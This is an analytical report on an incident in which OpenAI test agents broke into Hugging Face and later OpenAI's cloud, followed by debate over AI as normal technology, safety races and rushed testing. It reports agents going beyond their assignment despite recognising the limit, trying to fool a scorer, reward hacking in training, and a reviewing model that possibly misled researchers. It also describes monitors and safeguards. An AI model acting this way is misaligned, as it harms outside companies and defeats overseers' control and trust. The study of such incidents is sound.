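OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part.

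Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had the test answers that early accounts said they were after. Within hours of meeting on the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their later effort trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

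Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their assignment but went ahead, while a few declined.

The investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the study period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether better safeguards would have worked. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The researchers said that, apart from cuts they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They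 took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers needed that access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The count of agents involved is fairly secure, since the researchers traced a sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that they had records of over 90% of the relevant activity. Their account of the agents' motives deserves less confidence because it depends more on Sol's reading.

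### A research prototype and a product

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a model the public has never been able to use. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that it would be released. A week later the company corrected this and said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had built it at a scale comparable to its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it.

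Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the prototype would have contributed to OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by producing training data. Another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, also misbehaved. On 19 July, agents running on it regained administrator access to the shared service and then broke into OpenAI's cloud systems.

The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release status changed during the incident. At the US government's request, OpenAI had first offered Sol only to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), which reported that general release began on 9 July. The tests resumed two days before that, and anyone could sign up to use Sol by the time Sol agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said on 28 July that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part, which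 was accurate only because Sol had already been released.

Customers, however, were using Sol through products with safeguards that the agents under test lacked: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI tested these safeguards on the same kind of task. With the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

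These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them already knowing what had gone wrong. Its finding that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' behaviour is less informative, because the agents' assigned task was to hack, and the classifiers would also have flagged an honest attempt at the test.

### Was building the models the mistake?

On one reading, the incident confirms that building powerful models is dangerous in itself. The prototype had no customers and no launch date, and it still attacked another company. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence).

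Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that agents had probed their surroundings more as the run went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and got the reward. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

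But the attack on Hugging Face also depended on how OpenAI used the models. It required OpenAI to run tens of thousands of agents, give some of them enough computing to work for days, and set them tasks that many could not solve. In OpenAI's experiments, changing the instructions and software around the model made a very large difference, which it should not have done if capability and training were enough to produce an attack.

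A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs so many copies. If the same factor had applied in July, 700 attackers would have become seven. This estimate is crude because OpenAI measured a tendency in an experiment, while the real agents were urging one another on. Seven agents would also have had far less help. But a single agent found the credentials and the first way in, and hundreds then copied it.

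### Haste without a launch

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, blames OpenAI's conduct. His *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* argues that AI companies already knew automated hacking systems might ignore the limits of a test, and that OpenAI became careless while trying to catch up with Anthropic. He relies on the Financial Times, which spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, they described increasingly aggressive training methods in a race over cybersecurity skills, and some said OpenAI had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident.

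The claim about a race rests on these people's accounts, but OpenAI's own chronology supports the charge of weak operations. Staff saw the message board in May, received an alarm in June and found a serious break-in on 5 July. The tests were running again two days later. The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of what the team had learned in May. OpenAI has conceded that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals.

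Security specialists also criticised the sandbox. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents had not needed that connection. A commentary in Lawfare objected that OpenAI's first announcement described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

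If this reading is right, a company can cut corners even without a product deadline. The prototype had no release date. Sol launched the same week, but no evidence connects the launch to OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. OpenAI restarted them because it thought it had fixed the fault. The Financial Times' sources described a race over what models could do. That race may still have had a commercial motive, since Newport traces it to the attention Anthropic won with Mythos.

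Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them off after 5 July, would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so carelessness is a good explanation for its timing. It doesn't explain why agents carried on even though they recognised the attack as out of bounds, and it fits less well with the similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, unless all three companies were careless. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch its sandboxes whenever a model breaks out, but can't anticipate everything a creative AI might try.

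### Protections for customers, and few for research

OpenAI emphasises a third explanation, alongside the faults in training. It had built strong protections for the models it releases but had not extended them to all its internal tests. Before the incident, it had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but none covered these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

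This reading explains the case of Sol better than the others do. In the same week, OpenAI was selling Sol with several layers of protection and running it without them in a test, where it helped to attack another company. This reading also helps to explain why OpenAI took so long to notice, since the company had been most careful where customers could see the results.

The estimate about the monitors is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident. More alarms might not have helped. Staff received one on 27 June, understood roughly what was happening and let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause work after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

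OpenAI could not have measured the maximum hacking ability of Sol and the prototype with every product safeguard switched on. According to Fortune (2026), it turned the limits off on purpose to see what the models could do without them. Such a test requires turning off the classifiers, but the monitors can stay on, and the models need better isolation than in ordinary use. The attack happened during the kind of test that companies run to make releases safer, so a rule that required more testing before release, without protecting the tests, could have made such an accident more likely.

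The third reading has the best support, but it does not explain why the agents were willing to attack. Explaining that requires the evidence from training. A product release is not the cause under any of the three readings, but the incident does not show how much harm customers might do with a released model.

Protecting research also slowed it down. In its first announcement, OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". It paused training after the attack, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August. Axios reported that the release of Astra was also delayed.

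## The argument that danger comes from release and use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and that the pace of research matters much less. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, notes that a normal technology can still bring financial bubbles, monopolies and an early period of "safety chaos".

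Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A long chain of causes lies between a gain in capability and its effects on society, and the benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. People therefore need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development". This conclusion rests on four claims:

- Research, products and everyday use advance at different speeds, and everyday use is the slowest.
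- A capability does harm only when someone gives the system access, tools and authority.
- Institutions can govern those steps.
- Safety work does most good there, outside the model.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Applications are the products that developers build with those methods. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using the products, which takes time because they have to change how they work. In his July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and a later reorganisation of work. He expects the reorganisation to take decades and thinks it has barely begun.

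A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Their main historical example is the electric factory. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric generator and leaving everything else alone. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

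Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The case explains why hospitals are cautious, but it is also a warning, because doctors were already using the tool when its faults emerged.

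### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A model able to run a power station has a capability, but it has power over the station only if it has access to the controls. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence generally expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from turning into power.

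Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. Monitors watch for unusual behaviour, automatic cut-outs stop a system that crosses a limit, and designers make important actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every step, because they think that person would end up approving everything without checking.

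They also expect organisations to extend trust to AI systems gradually. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that institutions can govern these steps. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But crashes are easy to see and to blame on a company, and the authorities could take a licence away. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because researchers still disagree about how much harm it caused and regulators were slow to act. Their claim about institutions therefore holds best where harm is visible and some authority can stop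 it, and an accident inside an AI company's network may meet neither condition.

### Defences outside the model

A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be planning an advertising campaign or a fraud, and each step of a fraud can look innocent by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be at the points where attacks arrive. For example, spam filters, safer browsers and staff training defend against fraudulent email, and checks on who buys dangerous materials defend against biological weapons. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned model.

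They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They object that nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and can fail all at once if someone leaks or steals a model. However, their example of a persuasive email suits their argument unusually well. A request to break into a particular hospital's network reveals much more about its purpose, so a filter inside or around the model has more information to judge it by. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such barriers deter casual attackers but doubt that they can stop determined ones.

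### The reply to the 2023 pause letter

Other critics had already argued, for different reasons, that public debate should concentrate on AI systems in use. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for at least a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Three days later the research institute DAIR (2023) published a reply by its founder Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of language models. The pause letter had cited that paper, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

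Gebru, Bender and colleagues wrote that harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They listed three harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading across the internet, and a few people were gaining more power. They wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI could do and shifted blame from its builders to the machine. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

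Some of the harms this reply lists happen while a company is building a model, which weakens the reply as an argument for concentrating on release. Artists lose control of their work when a developer collects it for training, and the workers who filter disturbing outputs may suffer before the product has any customers. A pause in training would have prevented some new harm of this kind, but it would not have affected systems already on sale.

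Present harms also don't rule out future ones. Since 2023, unreleased models have broken into another company's systems, so at least one danger that sounded hypothetical has become real. Gebru, Bender and colleagues' point about responsibility still applies, because OpenAI built those models, ran them and failed to watch them closely enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less exposed to surprises of this kind, because it assumes that AI will become far more capable.

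### Slow on average, fast at AI companies

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Many more people use it now. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still expected AI's large effects to take "decades, not months or years". The historian Lee Vinsel agrees in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting the technology in an entirely normal way.

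The number of users is weak evidence against this view, because the view concerns how deeply people use AI. Agents are a harder test for it, because they can do long tasks without people having to learn new habits first. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

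Narayanan thinks unreliability still holds agents back. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which would make it much less useful. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

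He also argues that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If so, an AI that did this part instantly would make an engineer at most one and a half times as fast. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, which would be impossible if AI left two thirds of their work unchanged. Research differs from ordinary software work, but unless their estimate was badly wrong, AI was already helping them with much more than code.

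Even if adoption is slow on average, it is fast at the companies that build AI, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on their own use of agents show. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but it does not protect against harm that starts inside a company where agents already do much of the work.

### Use inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that internal use is another kind of use, since a company can give a model access, tools and authority before the model has any customers. On this reading, the July attack on Hugging Face fits their account well, because OpenAI gave its agents plenty of computing power, an imperfectly sealed environment and too little supervision. They recommend better isolation and monitoring. They may not have endorsed this reading, however. *At a glance*, the list of their most important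 essays, runs to August 2026 and includes none on the attack.

This answer lets Narayanan and Kapoor keep saying that harm comes from use, but they can no longer infer their main conclusion, that the speed of development matters little. If training and testing a model as an agent counts as use, then building a model involves using it, and developing stronger models means running stronger agents.

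Much of what slows adoption elsewhere, such as cautious customers and product regulators, is also missing when an AI company's own engineers use a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in a low-stakes trial before anyone trusts it with something important, but in July the trial itself caused the harm.

They also predicted in 2025 that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue one objective over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations. OpenAI's research prototype, trained to persist at long tasks, was effective enough to break into Hugging Face. That incident counts against the prediction, though one case can't settle a claim about a whole class of agents.

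Narayanan and Kapoor approve of regulators who focus on how people use AI and largely leave development alone, apart from measures such as transparency rules. If internal use counts as use, those regulators would need to inspect a company before it sells anything, which is close to what METR recommends.

### One attacker with a strong model

A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory before using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Thompson, who had accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares, not on slow adoption.

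Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about software. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, and for years they have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download a fuzzer, but defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were painful, and recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

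Slow adoption makes this problem worse. An attacker can use a new model on the day it is released, but a hospital has to find money and staff and test each repair while it keeps treating patients. Project Glasswing's partners had the same difficulty when they found flaws faster than people could fix them. The delays that protect workers from sudden job losses also leave organisations open to attack for longer.

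Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for biology. An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon also faces delays, because they still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But this only helps if governments act, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government's record is poor.

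They doubt that restricting access to models would achieve much, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and hostile states can catch up just as quickly. Restrictions would gain "a few months" at most. They accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

But if they are right about those few months, the pace of research matters more than they acknowledge. Suppose attackers get a capability a few months after a company first builds it, and nobody can lengthen that gap much. The deadline for defenders then depends mainly on when the company builds the model, so slower research would delay it more than a later release would.

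Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments could not enforce strict limits without controlling what people research and publish. They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and necessary for nuclear weapons. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it considered them dangerous. It later relaxed those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a serious objection to controlling research, but it doesn't show that fast research is harmless.

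### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. It was published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. In November 2025 the two sides and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk.

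Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but that it would stop being one if someone built and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. They used the term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply.

More surprisingly, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed to several measures that apply before release. In the joint statement, they call for independent auditors to evaluate models during training as well as at the end, and recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They say that AI should not have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies, and warn that rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that risks arise only at deployment, unless deployment includes companies' internal use of models.

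The remaining disagreement is whether a company could build strong AGI mainly inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. They also expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI surpasses people, so they consider it essential to solve alignment first.

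Narayanan defended his position in his July 2026 talk, but said it held only "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He argued that the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. A system that automatically tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the best ones has improved its successor, but that is far from replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas advance AI. In August he and Kapoor published two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

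He also argued that self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medicines, for instance, often need trials that involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and better computation alone can't remove that delay. The example is convincing for cures but less so for dangers, because a company must complete the trials before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI system that breaks into computers needs no one's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

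## How competition for customers cuts safety work

Many people expect competition between AI companies to favor the less cautious, although Waymo outlasted its less cautious rivals in self-driving cars. If a company holds back a finished model for another month of testing, some customers may leave for a rival that tested less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, gives this as an example of how investing heavily in reducing risk can put a firm at a disadvantage to less cautious ones. On this view, a model that would be fairly safe if its developer took its time could be dangerous if the developer were in a hurry.

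### How long a company tests

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real company.

Suppose a company has trained a model and must decide how many weeks, *t*, to test it before release. Without testing, the model would cause an expected *L* = 100 million dollars of harm. The company fixes the faults that testing finds, but the easiest faults turn up first, so each week of testing reduces the harm by less than the one before. The expected harm after *t* weeks is *L*·e^(−*t*/τ). With τ = 4 weeks, four weeks of testing cut the harm to about 37 million dollars and eight weeks to about 14 million. Each week of delay costs the company *c* = 1.5 million dollars in lost business. The company bears only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest.

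A company that cares only about money will test until another week would save it no more than the week costs, which happens at *t* = τ·ln(*sL*/(τ*c*)).

| Share of the harm the company bears | Cost of a week's delay ($ million) | Weeks of testing | Expected harm left at release ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (*s* = 1) | 1.5 | 11.3 | 6 |
| A fifth (*s* = 0.2) | 1.5 | 4.8 | 30 |
| A fifth (*s* = 0.2), with a rival about to launch | 3 | 2.0 | 60 |
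| All of it (*s* = 1), with a rival about to launch | 3 | 8.5 | 12 |

The rival doubles the cost of delay, which shortens testing by 2.8 weeks in both cases. A company that bears all the harm still tests for two months, but one that bears a fifth of it would have tested for less than five weeks even without the rival, and would not test at all if delay cost it 5 million dollars a week. Competition is therefore most dangerous where companies bear little of the harm their mistakes cause.

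Shorter testing isn't always worse, however. Suppose the company automates its tests so that they find faults four times as fast (τ = 1). With *s* = 0.2 and no rival, it then tests for only 2.6 weeks, but the harm left at release falls from 30 million dollars to 7.5 million. The formula also assumes that somebody is looking for the fault, and extra weeks make no difference if nobody has thought to test for it.

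### A race to build

The calculation treats the rival's launch date as fixed, but the rival is making a calculation too. When either company cuts safety work to launch sooner, it gives the other a reason to do the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out the outcome of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

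Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. A team that reduces its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win. Doing so also makes its own AI more likely to cause a disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by reducing safety.

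When μ, the importance of skill relative to safety shortcuts, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. The risk also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more in deciding the race and teams gain less by cutting safety.

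Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams knows its own capability, or if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to build AI between teams that have no customers, though people often cite the model in arguments about rushed products. The winner collects the whole prize when it finishes, and the disaster comes from the finished AI, whether or not anyone has released it. The model's enmity between teams could apply to two governments as well as to two companies. If the model is accurate, a law that only delayed product launches would barely reduce the danger.

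A race to sell AI has lower stakes in some respects, because the second-best chatbot still earns money and a company can usually withdraw a bad product. But the companies race again every few months, and each launch is a new opportunity to cut corners on safety.

More recent work on the number of competitors reached a similar conclusion to the 2013 model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

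### Why AI companies bear little of the harm

The share *s* is less than 1 in every industry, since no company pays for all the damage it does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives reasons to expect *s* to be especially low in AI. Companies in other industries make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue and regulators set rules. But customers can't judge how safe a complex AI model is, and often its developer can't either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company also has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country.

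Competition also pushes companies to be first. If one company saves time by testing less, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to do the same. Once they all test less, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues call this "race to the bottom" a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they all took more care, yet each gains by taking less.

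Drug companies also profit from launching early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and reputation have raised minimum safety standards to a level most people accept. Such protections can fail. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

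The three authors noted that their argument depends on an advantage in being first, which may not exist. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that latecomers usually do better. The authors also wrote that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another, share the gains from cooperating, and all stand to lose if everyone cuts corners. It also helps if a company risks little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

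*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a paper written for the company, warned that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety. Five years later, OpenAI's own employees accused it of making this mistake.

### When rivals hold back, and when they don't

Companies don't always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

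If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by pausing for a while even when its rival is reckless. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows, earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to keep it racing.

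In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because a disaster would ruin them too. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user, or an image tool that humiliates a stranger, doesn't end anyone's profits. Companies in the model therefore have some reason to cooperate to prevent catastrophes, but hardly any to prevent everyday harms, which have been far more common so far.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy can make restraint harder. A firm that can hide its best model for a long time before deploying it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, but in the earlier model each team chooses once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to each other, which is closer to how AI companies behave. A weakness in this part of their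 analysis is that it assumes a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, whereas OpenAI's unreleased prototype attacked Hugging Face in July.

Experiments on how people behave in such races are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

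Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the two researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. These two patterns are weaker evidence, because the researchers had not set out to test for them. An unsafe move in the game also endangered only the player who made it, whereas the main reason to worry about AI companies is the danger to others. Still, the players' behavior fits several OpenAI employees' descriptions of a company that hurries because it is afraid of falling behind.

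### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The most detailed evidence of rushed testing concerns OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big trial of its new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Three people told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

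OpenAI accepted the basic facts, and the dispute is about whether one week was enough time for the tests. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests took a week, which was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand, and company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

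More testing time would probably have changed nothing. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the report describes no catastrophe that a longer test would have caught. But OpenAI's leaders fixed the release date before they knew the test results. The fallback plan would have protected the public from a more dangerous model only if testers could recognise the danger within a week.

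Short testing periods may miss dangerous capabilities. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, a model from the previous generation, and according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, they discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving testers just days to assess a model. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model was o3 and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Some of OpenAI's most demanding tests involve retraining a model on specialised data to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company had reportedly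 run these tests only on older, weaker models. It also sometimes tested an unfinished version of a model and then released a later one, which a former employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the ones it released, and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The point about automation is partly right, as the example with τ = 1 shows. But automation can speed up only the tests that somebody has already designed, and it helps less with discovering dangers nobody has thought of. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI would skip the retraining tests on its stronger models.

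Of the OpenAI cases, this one gives the best reason to think that extra time could prevent harm, though it describes a risk rather than an actual accident.

### The update that flattered its users

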